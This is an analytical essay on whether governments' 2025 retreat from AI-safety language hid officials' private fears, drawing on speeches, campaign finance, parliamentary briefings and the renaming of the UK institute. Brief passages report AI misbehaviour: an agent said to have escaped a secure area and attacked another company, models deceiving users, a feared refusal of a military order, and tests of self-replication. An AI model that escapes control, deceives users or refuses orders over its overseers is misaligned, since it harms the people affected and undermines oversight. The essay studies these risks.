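In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the safety institute's successor, then replaced him while he was still being onboarded. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, noted that Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration over military use of its models. The department said only that it had decided to go in another direction. If the dispute was the reason, Burns lost the job over his connection to a company that had refused a Pentagon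 request, rather than for warning about AI. His replacement also came more than a year after the retreat.

### What Washington wanted from its allies

In Paris, Vance warned foreign governments against tightening regulation of American technology companies. Ten days later, on 21 February, Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs and other measures against countries that imposed digital taxes, fines or burdensome rules on those companies. Both men objected to laws that cost American businesses money. A European leader could have repeated the warning about human extinction in Paris without violating either demand, as long as her government did not impose such measures on the companies.

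The threats could still have affected speeches indirectly. A minister who says that AI might kill everyone will soon have to explain why she isn't regulating it. If fear of tariffs stops her from regulating it, the easiest way to avoid the question is to stop talking about the danger. She would be censoring herself to protect a trade deal, even though nobody had threatened her for what she said.

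Most of the evidence about allies concerns laws too. On the day Vance spoke, Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) observed that Europe seemed to be reconsidering its strict approach. Anonymous sources said that British ministers had delayed their AI bill to please Trump. The best example of a possible effect on words is the renaming of the British institute. *From Turing to Tomorrow* suggests that it "perhaps" reflected a wish to match American language, but this is a guess about motive. *Position* (2026), a paper on what AI tests can prove, treats the renaming of the British institute, the American institute and the summits as having independent causes, even though the changes all went in the same direction.

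The dates help in some cases and not in others:

| Who | When they changed their language | First sign of American pressure | Which came first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | New summit theme by May 2024; warnings gone by February 2025 | Trump's return, January 2025 | The theme did. The warnings are hard to date |
| EU member states | Endorsed the Paris statement by 6 February 2025 | Trump's return; Vance's explicit warning on 11 February | The endorsement preceded the warning |
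| Von der Leyen | Some time between September 2023 and 11 February 2025 | The same | Unclear |
| British ministers | Between 6 November 2024 and 14 February 2025 | The same | Probably the pressure, if they were watching Washington |
| US research partners | From early March 2025 | Trump's order of 23 January | The pressure |

European governments may have expected Vance's threats, since Trump had used tariffs in his first term. But supporting that version of the cascade account would require emails or memos from January 2025 showing that officials were worried about tariffs.

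### Money for optimists

Leaders also had something to gain by talking about opportunity. Parmy Olson wrote in a column carried by the Taipei Times that Macron used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of investment in AI and to promote French technology. Von der Leyen had €50 billion to announce. Both had reason to talk about these investments whatever they thought about the risk of extinction.

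In Kuran's equations, such a reward has the same effect as a penalty. In the earlier example with invented payoffs, officials lost four points for voicing concern, and those who cared least fell silent. A four-point bonus for staying off the subject would have raised everyone's threshold by as much as the penalty did, because each official compares the total payoff for speaking with the total for staying silent. So a reward can also lead people to hide their views, and a worried minister might assure investors that the dangers are imaginary. But none of the leaders in Paris needed to go that far, and a speaker hides very little by focusing on investment when that is the topic of the speech.

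British officials had incentives to be optimistic and to avoid sounding cautious before Vance spoke in Paris. Kyle said in 2024 that he was dealing with companies that outspent "our entire British state" on innovation, and that ministers should approach them with humility and "statecraft". *From Turing to Tomorrow* lists fear of losing foreign, particularly American, investment as one possible reason Labour did not legislate at once. In January 2025, the government replaced the head of the competition regulator, whose plans for promoting growth it found inadequate.

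Any British official who read the news that week could see that seeming lukewarm about growth might end a career. British ministers imposed this penalty for their own reasons, and it gave officials a motive unrelated to Vance to keep quiet about AI's dangers.

### The charge of fear-mongering

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending rules or regulators to suit a company's interests. Sacks was replying to a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and he also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

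Vance had made a similar argument in February without naming a company. Sacks's version comes much closer to penalising speech, because he treated Clark's warning itself as the offence. It is also hard to answer, because if Clark keeps warning people, Sacks can call it more fear-mongering, and if Clark stops, he seems to have conceded the point. The accusation isn't absurd, since large companies sometimes benefit from rules that small ones can't afford to follow. But it gives the public a reason to dismiss anyone in the industry who sounds worried, including people who are sincere.

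Anthropic's leaders kept talking about risk, but they spent part of their reply stressing how much they agreed with the administration. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the government in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, aligned himself with Vance. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) describes that response and the support Anthropic received from Hoffman, a well-known technology investor. Amodei and Clark may have agreed with the administration on those points all along, but they now had a reason to emphasize that agreement publicly.

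Companies could also make it harder to voice concern about AI safety. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to an Encode employee named Calvin as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Encode, a three-person group, had helped with SB 53, California's AI safety law. The group publicly accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate it, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI was in a legal fight with Elon Musk at the time. Its executive Jason Kwon replied that the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with its competitors, and that subpoenas are a normal way to gather information.

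### Campaign money

The technology industry also began raising money to defeat politicians who wanted to regulate it. In September 2025 Meta launched a super PAC, a campaign group that can spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate, and promised to put "tens of millions" into state politics. Leading the Future, a larger network, received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). The network targeted politicians who pushed for state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*).

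Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress. He had led work on the RAISE Act, which makes large AI companies report on their safeguards against catastrophic risks. Newsday reported that the group opposed his original bill, accepted a modified version that became law, and still opposed him. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports that it spent about $8 million against him. Because the group had already accepted the modified version, the spending looks more like a warning to other legislators than an attempt to change the law.

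Bores lost his primary in June 2026. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same law, and Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks made him famous (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Fortune (2026) counted 35 elections by then in which AI companies had got very little for their money. By 6 November, groups favouring light regulation had spent $27.9 million on the midterm elections and their pro-safety and populist opponents had spent $44.4 million, according to figures compiled by Gage.

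Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost their races that month. Chow (2026) attributed part of the backlash to anger over data centres in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, so those results don't prove that warning about catastrophe wins votes. But they suggest that the penalty for voicing concern was smaller than it looked in 2025.

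The accusation of fear-mongering and the super PACs came too late to explain why officials stopped talking about AI safety in February 2025. At most, they could have kept people who were already silent from speaking up.

### Who kept talking

Some current and former officials kept warning about AI throughout 2025. The cascade account predicts that they had less to lose than those who stayed quiet, were more worried, or both.

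Some cases fit the theory of preference falsification well. In September, as the UN General Assembly began, more than 200 people called for an international agreement by the end of 2026 on "red lines", things nobody should allow AI to do. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) named the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories. Neither had an election to win or a trade deal to protect. But another signatory, Wojciech Zaremba, co-founded OpenAI, which might one day have to obey those red lines.

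At the Security Council that week, China's representative said it was essential that AI remain under human control, and Russia's representative warned of an arms race that could endanger "humanity's very existence". Neither country had much American goodwill to lose by saying so, and both may have enjoyed sounding more responsible than Washington, so their speeches are not good evidence of private fear.

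Governments with more to lose also took part. Britain's David Lammy told the Security Council that superintelligence was "on the horizon", though that is a forecast and he might have meant it hopefully. Policymakers from Finland, Singapore and India joined people from the Canadian safety institute on a panel at AI Safety Connect, an event on red lines held during the same UN meeting. No American official spoke there, according to Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety*. All four countries trade heavily with the United States. They may have been willing to attend because few people in Washington notice a specialist panel, or because talking about AI safety abroad was never risky enough for the cascade account to hold.

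California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025, saying it struck "the right balance". As a Democrat who often fought with Trump, he could expect little from the White House and had more to fear from the technology companies in his own state. Yet he had vetoed a stricter AI safety bill in September 2024, when Biden was still president and the word "safety" was easier to use. SB 53 required less of companies, which probably explains his change better than any change in the risk of speaking about safety.

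Members of Congress are harder to explain with the theory. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page on the website of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, collects statements that politicians of both parties made in the summer of 2025. One described superintelligence as among "the largest existential threats" facing the country. Another feared that the race to lead in AI was also a race "to be the first to lose control". The website's creators chose quotations that support their case, so the collection can't show how common such views were, but it does show that some Republicans kept speaking about the subject while their own president was dismissing it.

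These Republicans were taking some risk, because although a president can't fire members of Congress, he can back their rivals in the next primary. One speaker objected to a ten-year ban on state AI laws, refusing to vote for "the development of skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Defending states' rights is popular among Republicans, so tying the warning to that cause may have made it less risky.

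A fair test would compare people who were equally worried and measure what each risked by speaking, separately from whether they spoke. If we assumed that everyone who kept speaking risked little, no speaker could be evidence against the theory. The closest case to such a test is the response to the threatened dismissals at NIST in February 2025, when Secreto, who had already left the Commerce Department, criticised the cuts on the record. The institute's own scientists risked the most by speaking, but the government had also not authorised them to speak, and most civil servants would have stayed silent for that reason alone.

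## What did officials believe in private?

A government scientist who said nothing about AI risk in early 2025 may have feared for her job, stopped worrying about AI, or never worried about it. The third test concerns what people like her thought when they could answer without repercussions. The cascade account depends on this test more than on the other four, because officials who weren't worried had no concerns to hide.

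### Four kinds of silence

Suppose four ministerial advisers each put a warning about catastrophic AI risk into a speech in 2023 and left it out in 2025. The first is as worried as ever but thinks the warning would now get her into trouble. The second has read more and concluded that people had overstated the danger. The third never believed the warning, and included it because every other government was issuing one. The fourth has never thought about the risk, and copied the warning from a briefing that no longer included it in 2025.

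| Private state in 2025 | What she would tell a trusted friend | What she would do if speaking became safe |
|---|---|---|
| Still worried | The danger is as serious as she said in 2023 | Speak up again soon, without needing new evidence |
| Persuaded the risk was overstated | A particular argument or finding changed her mind | Stay quiet until she sees new evidence |
| Never much worried | She was going along with others in 2023 | Stay quiet, unless warnings become fashionable again |
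| Not thinking about it | She has no settled view | Say whatever the next briefing contains |

An adviser who stopped talking about AI safety in 2025 was hiding a concern only if she was still worried. If she was never much worried, she had feigned concern in 2023, and her silence in 2025 was closer to her real view. If most officials were like her, the retreat was the kind of cascade Kuran usually writes about, in which one person voices a hidden view and others who share it follow. Vance would have been the first to voice it, in Paris.

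### Vance before and after Paris

As a senator, Vance already held the view he later expressed in Paris. At a hearing in July 2024, he made the same argument about self-interested companies, whose heads come to Congress to talk about "the terrible safety dangers of this new technology". Welch notes in *Vance on China, Econ, and AI* that this was four days before Trump chose him as his running mate. Three days before the hearing, a Republican committee had approved the platform's attack on Biden's AI order, so Vance's opinion was also politically convenient.

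Vance sounded less certain three months after Paris. The columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him in Rome for a podcast episode that Metacast's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025) dates to 21 May. When they discussed whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said, "The honest answer to that is that I don't know." He was concerned that China might not pause too. Axios' *First look* (2026) mentions that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by the nonprofit AI Futures Project in which companies race to build superhuman AI. In one of its two endings, they lose control of the AI and humanity dies.

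Vance seems more likely to have learned about AI risk after his Paris speech than to have hidden a fear of it when he spoke. He mocked hand-wringing about safety in that speech in February 2025, and *AI 2027* came out two months later. If it alarmed him, he became alarmed after the speech, and he then discussed the subject on a public podcast.

His answer about China also suggests a reason for silence that Kuran's theory doesn't cover. An official might think that AI could escape human control, but also that China would win if America slowed down. She might avoid public warnings because they would strengthen the case for a pause, which she considers even more dangerous. She would be leaving out something she believes in order to promote a policy, not because of social pressure. From the outside, we couldn't tell her from a colleague who kept quiet because he was scared of the president.

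Welch faced a similar puzzle over Vance's opinion of Trump. Vance once called Trump a "total fraud" and wondered whether he was "America's Hitler", then joined his ticket a few years later. Welch writes that Vance may have sold out, may have changed his mind, or may still have no special regard for Trump and be using him to help the voters he cares about. Welch thinks that nobody but Vance knows which is true, and that Vance may not know either. There is much less evidence of Vance's private views on AI. In September 2026 he spoke of "weird spiritual dark energy" around some uses of AI, a remark that Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) contrasts with the administration's usual tone. But he said this too late for it to show what he thought in Paris, and he was speaking to a Christian podcaster who had asked him about the end times.

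### Ministers in and out of office

Peter Kyle does not seem to have hidden his concern about AI, although he had looked like a more likely case. Within days of renaming the British institute in February 2025, he spoke about the risks at the Munich Security Conference. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) quotes him as saying that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". He cited the International AI Safety Report and warned that the risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

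Kyle dropped the word "safety" and delayed a law, but he kept voicing the fear. This weakens the British case for a reverse cascade, since his change of tone had looked like its best-timed evidence. Either the warning carried little political risk, or he judged that defence officials would welcome it and investors would not. If he was choosing his words by audience, the Munich speech doesn't show what he believed in private either. Still, Munich was an odd place for a minister afraid of annoying Washington to give this warning, since American officials attend the conference every year.

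Former ministers can speak more freely than serving ones, and some in Britain have warned about AI. Viscount Camrose, who was minister for AI in the government that hosted the Bletchley summit, has since signed a statement that cites the risk of extinction. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists him alongside Anneliese Dodds, a Labour minister until February 2025. Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, also signed. According to CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he said superintelligent AI "would be the most perilous technological development" since people gained the ability to wage nuclear war.

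Camrose's signature is some evidence that some people in the 2023 government meant what they said. It is not evidence of hidden concern, because he lost his post in the July 2024 election and so never had to choose between keeping it and speaking up in 2025. He is also a Conservative, and the statement criticises a Labour government for a promise it hasn't kept. Dodds's signature is more interesting because she had been bound by the government's line until shortly before. But her job was in international development, and ministers rarely sign campaign statements on other departments' business, whatever their views.

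### The case that 2023 was the pretence

Some people were glad to see the safety language go, for reasons unrelated to Trump. Two weeks after the Paris summit, MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, welcomed a chance to marginalise "so-called existential risks" permanently. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, does not oppose regulation. He thinks advanced models could help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons, spread disinformation and carry out new kinds of cyberattack, and that public institutes should test for all of these risks.

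He objects instead to the fear that AI will escape human control and threaten the species, which he considers far-fetched and a distraction from the real dangers. He argues that the phrase "AI safety" had always suggested this fear, making the institutes look like "hot-beds" of worry about extinction when they were testing models such as OpenAI's o1 for practical hazards. On this view, the new British name corrected a misleading label. He hoped the institute would keep testing for bias and regretted that Britain and America had not signed the Paris statement, since their signatures would have made the shift harder to reverse.

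An official who agreed with all this could have deleted "AI safety" from a speech and still asked for a bigger testing budget without feeling dishonest.

MacCarthy also suggests that in 2023 policymakers were embarrassed to endorse "science-fiction fears" but afraid to dismiss them completely. In his account, they settled on "AI safety" because the term was vague enough to cover the risks they cared about while keeping the alarmed experts happy. This is a claim of preference falsification, but in 2023 rather than during the 2025 retreat. If he is right, officials had been keeping quiet about their doubts and stopped doing so in Paris.

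He doesn't name any of these policymakers or quote anything they said in private, so his account of their feelings is a guess. It fits Macron, who let France sign the Bletchley warning and attacked the AI Act a few weeks later. It fits Sunak less well, because an embarrassed prime minister could have spoken only about cyberattacks, but Sunak quoted the statement on extinction and organised a summit around frontier models. Like von der Leyen, though, he was quoting other people's fear, which doesn't show that he shared it.

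If many officials had only been pretending to worry about existential risk in 2023, some of them should have said so once it was safe. The officials who sneered at existential risk in 2025, such as Kratsios, were mostly newcomers who had never endorsed the warnings. The leaders who had endorsed them stopped repeating them. This is weak evidence against a cascade of officials revealing their private doubts, since politicians seldom admit that they exaggerated.

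MacCarthy reports two replies from the other side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said, "You cannot have innovation without safety." This doesn't really answer MacCarthy, who also wants models tested. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had called in 2023 for a pause in giant AI experiments, complained that Paris had "guillotined" the process that began at Bletchley, which was what MacCarthy was celebrating.

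A better reply is that the line between real and speculative risks is hard to draw. In February 2025, a terrorist attack with an AI-designed pathogen was also a forecast, based on tests and expert judgement, and MacCarthy accepted that forecast while rejecting the one about control. His distinction became harder to defend in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that an agent it was testing had escaped a secure area and attacked another company, as Ahmed (2026) reports in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*. The incident was a failure of control, though far short of extinction. But it doesn't show what officials thought eighteen months earlier, when a well-informed person could still sincerely agree with MacCarthy.

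### People who never had the conversation

Many policymakers may have had no opinion to hide. The head of CeSIA, a French think tank that works on AI safety, estimated in a 2026 forum post, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a single serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. The post sorts policymakers into levels:

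- at level 0, they know that serious people think there is a big problem;
- at level 1, they are convinced of it themselves;
- at level 2, they push for action;
- at level 3, they keep pushing even when it costs them something or leaves them isolated.

At least a third of the policymakers the author had met in international forums had not reached level 0. At the other end, the author counted about three members of the US Congress at level 3, who would have the lowest thresholds in Kuran's model.

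These figures are one person's impressions from meetings, mostly in Europe and at international bodies, and the author admits to knowing less about the United States. The post also declares a conflict of interest. CeSIA briefs policymakers, and the post argues that funders should pay for more briefings, so a finding of widespread ignorance helps its case. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, has the same kind of stake. He told The Epoch Times, for *More than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*, that "most lawmakers still have not heard about superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*, by a political commentator without that stake, is milder. It grants that technology people are partly right to think politicians don't understand AI, but adds that technology people don't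 understand public policy very well either.

Records of meetings are firmer evidence, although they show only whom officials listened to. The CeSIA post cites a count of 97 meetings about AI that senior people at the European Commission held in 2023, of which 84 were with companies and their lobbyists, 12 with civil-society groups and one with academics. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza reports that British ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with industry between late 2024 and the end of 2025. Industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one at the technology department. Officials could still have heard about the dangers of AI from industry, since the heads of several leading AI companies had signed the statement on extinction. Von der Leyen read that statement out in 2023, the same year as the Commission meetings.

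The CeSIA estimate has little bearing on Sunak, von der Leyen or Kyle, who had all cited expert warnings in public and so had considered the danger. It matters more for the many delegations that approved the Bletchley text in 2023 and the Paris text in 2025. If most of their ministers never had a view on the danger, the drafters could remove the warning without anyone feeling that they had hidden something.

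The post also reports an objection from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. He thinks that many policymakers have heard of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at every kind of task, and have chosen to dismiss it. After a summit in Delhi in 2026, he said that people in global policy circles consider the subject impolite and even a little discrediting, because they see AGI as an American imperialist idea. If so, officials outside the United States had a reason unrelated to tariffs to avoid the topic, since they might not have wanted to sound as if they were promoting Silicon Valley. Ball's description is consistent with both sincere disbelief and hidden worry, and there was probably some of each.

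### Briefings in the British parliaments

ControlAI, a group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has gathered the most evidence on what happens when someone does talk to politicians about the risk. In late 2024 its staff began meeting British parliamentarians one by one and asking each to sign a statement. Those who sign repeat the experts' warning about extinction, agree that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and ask the government to deliver the binding rules it promised.

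Leticia García Martínez led the briefings. By May 2025 she had met more than 70 parliamentarians from Westminster and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and one in three had signed the statement. Her later account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, covers 140 first briefings up to February 2026, by which time more than 100 parliamentarians supported the statement. lgonza counted 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, including 93 at Westminster. The group began with no supporters and recruited most of these parliamentarians during 2025, while ministers were dropping the language of safety.

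García Martínez's descriptions suggest that most of these people were not revealing a worry they had been hiding. She found that 80 to 85 per cent were only somewhat familiar with AI, usually because they had tried a chatbot for small tasks. One staff member thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones". A parliamentarian assumed that if a company built something too dangerous, its board would step in. Many were surprised to learn that when a model deceives its users, no engineer has programmed it to. A private meeting with campaigners who shared the fear would have been a good place to admit it, but the people she describes mostly reacted as if they were hearing something new.

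However, she was trying to inform them, not to study why they had been quiet, and a campaigner who thinks she is breaking the news may not notice that someone already knew. She also warns that parliamentarians are polite and won't tell a visitor that her idea is stupid, so she sensibly gives more weight to signatures than to compliments. But a signature is also a public preference, and some MPs may have signed because constituents wrote to them or to oblige a colleague.

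The campaign is better evidence for Kuran's thresholds than for his hidden preferences. When García Martínez first showed the statement around Parliament, staff and MPs told her, "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." They misjudged their colleagues, as the dinner guests had misjudged one another. The first ten signatures were the hardest to get because early supporters saw more risk in taking a stance. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and MPs found it easier to join people they trusted. A parliamentarian calling for a ban on superintelligence wrote in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), "I am not alone in believing this matters," and pointed to the hundred others.

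The success rate also rose. García Martínez's early figure was one in three, and lgonza puts the rate for the whole campaign at about 48.5 per cent. If the early rate held for the first 70 of roughly 160 meetings, about 60 per cent of the people in later meetings would have signed. This estimate is rough because some meetings were follow-ups and some early contacts may have signed later. Thresholds could explain the rise, but so could a better sales pitch. The news could explain it too, and García Martínez mentions sexualised deepfakes and the speed of AI progress. Some MPs may also have taken fifty signatures as evidence that the danger was real, as in an informational cascade.

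lgonza's figures come with a warning, because the assessment's authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and ControlAI commented on their draft. The number of meetings is the campaign's own count. The names are easier to check, since many signatories have spoken publicly in their own words.

A speaker's use of those words also reveals little about her fears. Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative former minister, wants an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence, and CARE quotes him asking Britain to resume its leadership on "AI security". Luciana Berger, a Labour member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign there, told Ahmed that AI companies were racing towards something they admit could threaten humanity's existence. In the same interview she complained that Britain was being left behind and asked for serious investment in British AI. If a minister had made only those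 last remarks, a listener might have concluded that she had stopped worrying.

Most signatories are backbenchers or unelected peers, who had less to lose than the ministers whose silence needs explaining. Their signatures still show that in 2025 an ordinary British politician could warn about extinction under her own name, and that others found it fairly easy to do so after the first few dozen had.

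### Campaigners who left the danger out

The clearest example of people concealing concern about AI comes from civil-society groups, not officials. The CeSIA post describes a joint submission that about ten such groups made to an international consultation. Most of them had signed the public call for AI red lines, and privately they took catastrophic risk seriously. Their submission referred to "unacceptable risks" but didn't name any, not even cyberattacks. The groups wanted it to open further discussion, and they feared that a senior official who disagreed about a particular risk would throw it away before reading the rest.

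They invited CeSIA to sign. Its head hesitated for two weeks, pushed for the text to name the risks, then declined and sent a separate submission that named them. The author had given in to similar pressure before, when CeSIA removed the page about risks from its website to look more respectable. The author now considers that a mistake.

This comes very close to preference falsification, though on a strict reading it is self-censorship. The think tank hid its concern from one audience, but anyone could still look up who had signed the red-lines call. The evidence is unusually good because the author was part of the discussion, saw the reasoning and had little to gain from a story that makes the think tank's own behaviour look weak.

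If campaigners often avoid mentioning catastrophe because they expect officials to find it outlandish, they would help to produce the ignorance that the same author complains about. Officials would rarely hear about catastrophe from respectable organisations and would go on finding it outlandish, without needing to hide what they believe.

The author also searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance. "Cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. A reader pointed out that about 7 per cent raised loss of control using other words. The author accepted this but found only around ten that mentioned extinction or anything comparable. The author interprets the low number as a sign of self-censorship, but it could equally mean that most of the organisations don't think about extinction. A word search can't distinguish between these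 explanations.

### How anyone could find out

Semi-private meetings sometimes offer evidence of what officials believe. In April 2026, members of a congressional subcommittee held a discussion of AI that became "existential" as each of them aired their anxieties, according to the Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). But the members had different worries. One was concerned about pornographic fakes, another about civil servants feeding sensitive data to chatbots, and a third about a model that might refuse a military order on moral grounds. The meeting also took place more than a year after Paris, so it isn't reliable evidence of what officials believed in 2025.

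The same problem affects anyone who now says she was worried all along but has no document from the time to show it. Since the incidents of 2026, having been worried back then makes a person look good.

An anonymous survey would be much better evidence of what officials believe in private. The head of CeSIA suggests a related idea, giving civil servants and policymakers safe channels, perhaps anonymous joint statements, for saying what they already think in private. But only worried officials would sign a joint statement, so it couldn't show how common the worry was. A survey could, if it had separate questions about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A general question about whether AI is "a serious risk" would group people who fear extinction with people who fear fake videos.

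A civil servant may not trust even an anonymous form if she suspects that her department can trace it. Researchers who study sensitive opinions get around this with a list experiment. They give half the respondents a list of, say, four ordinary worries and ask only how many they share. The other half get the same list plus a fifth item, "losing control of an advanced AI system". If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.3, the difference of 0.4 means that about 40 per cent hold the extra worry, although nobody has revealed whether she is one of them. If only 10 per cent admit to it when they have to give their names, roughly 30 per cent are hiding it.

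The method needs a lot of people. With 100 officials in each group and answers that typically vary by about one item, the true figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 68 per cent. With 1,000 in each group, the range narrows to between 31 and 49 per cent. Researchers would also have had to run it in both 2023 and 2025 to see whether private worry had persisted. That is feasible for a large civil service, but the method is useless for the few dozen ministers and leaders whose speeches make up most of the retreat. For them, the best evidence will be early drafts of speeches, with crossed-out paragraphs and margin notes explaining the cuts.

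## Did the safety institutes change their work or only their names?

Officials' private beliefs are hard to establish, but much of their institutes' work is public. In 2025 Britain and the United States both removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names. If the scientists continued the same studies, officials may have kept the policy they wanted and given up only the word for it. They would then have misrepresented their preferences only in the name, and the retreat would have been smaller than it appeared from the speeches.

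A new label can protect a programme and its funding from political attack, because opponents find it harder to dismiss "AI security" as censorship or science fiction. But the name also influences what managers fund and who applies. An institute named for security will attract experts in cyberattacks and crime, and after enough rounds of hiring it may have few people left who want to study anything else.

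Drift of this kind would be slow. Suppose an institute has 100 scientists, a fifth of them leave each year, and managers hire every replacement for the new mission. After one year, 80 of the original scientists remain, and the research looks much the same. After three years 51 remain, and after five years 33. Anyone who checked a few months after the renaming would find little change, whether the new name was protecting the work or gradually changing it.

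Loss of control is the most useful subject to check for a change in the institutes' work. Tests for weapons and cyberattacks can be called either safety or security work. But security usually means protection from an adversary, and a model may escape its makers' control without an adversary being involved. Research on loss of control is therefore the most likely to suffer if researchers start choosing topics to fit the new name.

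### Ten days in February

Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the name would reflect a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

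The institute gained some new work. It would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home office, the ministry responsible for policing, to research, among other things, how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. It would also assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the Ministry of Defence.

Officials also wrote that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Dropping bias narrowed its work, because its founding paper had included it. Freedom of speech was an odder thing to give up. The founding paper included concerns about disinformation, but ministers had not set up the institute to rule on what people could say. Three days earlier in Paris, Vance had promised that American AI would never become a tool of censorship, and the British phrase reads more like a reply to him than a description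 of anything the scientists had been doing.

In the same release, Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, which is hard to reconcile with a new team, a new partner and a dropped subject. He tried to reconcile them on 24 February in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), which said that the new name "better reflects the team's essential remit, and the priorities they have always focussed ...". Within the previous ten days, the press release had announced a fresh start, saying that national security and protection from crime would "become founding principles" of Britain's approach from that day, more than a year after the institute was founded. The statement to Parliament instead presented them as continuity, saying they would "continue to be" a driving principle.

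Kyle also wrote that day to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee. Kyle (2025) said his department would deal with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on checking that businesses adopt AI responsibly. He added that the change brought the institute into line with public expectations, and that he had told its staff to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their makers had released them openly.

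At the end of the letter, Kyle turned to loss of control and repeated his Munich warning about risks "from the models themselves". He wrote that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, but that "we cannot afford to ignore them". The written statement contains nearly the same passage and adds that the institute would be critical to the task.

The press release does not mention this danger. Perhaps the press office thought that fraud and child abuse would mean more to newspaper readers, or perhaps ministers wanted the headline to match Washington's language and the details to reassure people who followed the subject. Kyle softened the label, but his letter still put the concern on the record, and he promised to place the letter in the libraries of both Houses of Parliament, where any journalist or diplomat could read it.

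### What the British institute did next

Ministers can promise continuity and then cut an institute's funding, so its budget and later research are better evidence than the letter. By November 2026 the American centre was receiving $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. So Britain was still funding its institute at around $80 million a year, 21 months after the renaming. That figure can't be compared exactly with the initial £100 million in 2023, which was not an annual sum. A government is unlikely to spend $80 million a year on a subject it has stopped caring about, but the total doesn't show how much went to each risk.

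The institute also kept studying loss of control. In April 2025 its researchers published RepliBench, a set of tests that measure whether a model could copy itself onto other computers and keep running there. Self-replication was one of the dangers in the founding paper. But the tests came out only about ten weeks after the renaming, so the researchers must have done most of the work under the old name.

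The Alignment Project is stronger evidence that the new name did not limit what the institute could study, because the institute launched it after the name changed. In July 2025 the institute announced a £15 million fund for outside researchers working on alignment, the problem of making an AI system behave as its makers intend. Canada's safety institute, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic were among the backers. This research has little to do with fraud or terrorism, so the programme should not have gone ahead if the new name had limited the institute's research to security.

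The British institute seems to have only relabelled its work on catastrophic risks, but its remit does seem to have narrowed on bias, which ministers openly moved elsewhere. This would make sense if ministers thought bias was the part of the agenda most likely to offend Washington, or if they had never wanted the institute to deal with it.

The renamed institute's work could still drift through its new partnerships. In response to the renaming, Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of the technology industry, read the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of frontier models. She argued that such models are themselves a security risk, because attackers can exploit their weaknesses and extract sensitive training data. She welcomed the possibility that the renamed institute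 would investigate this risk, but feared it would do so superficially and give the systems "a clean chit before they are ready".

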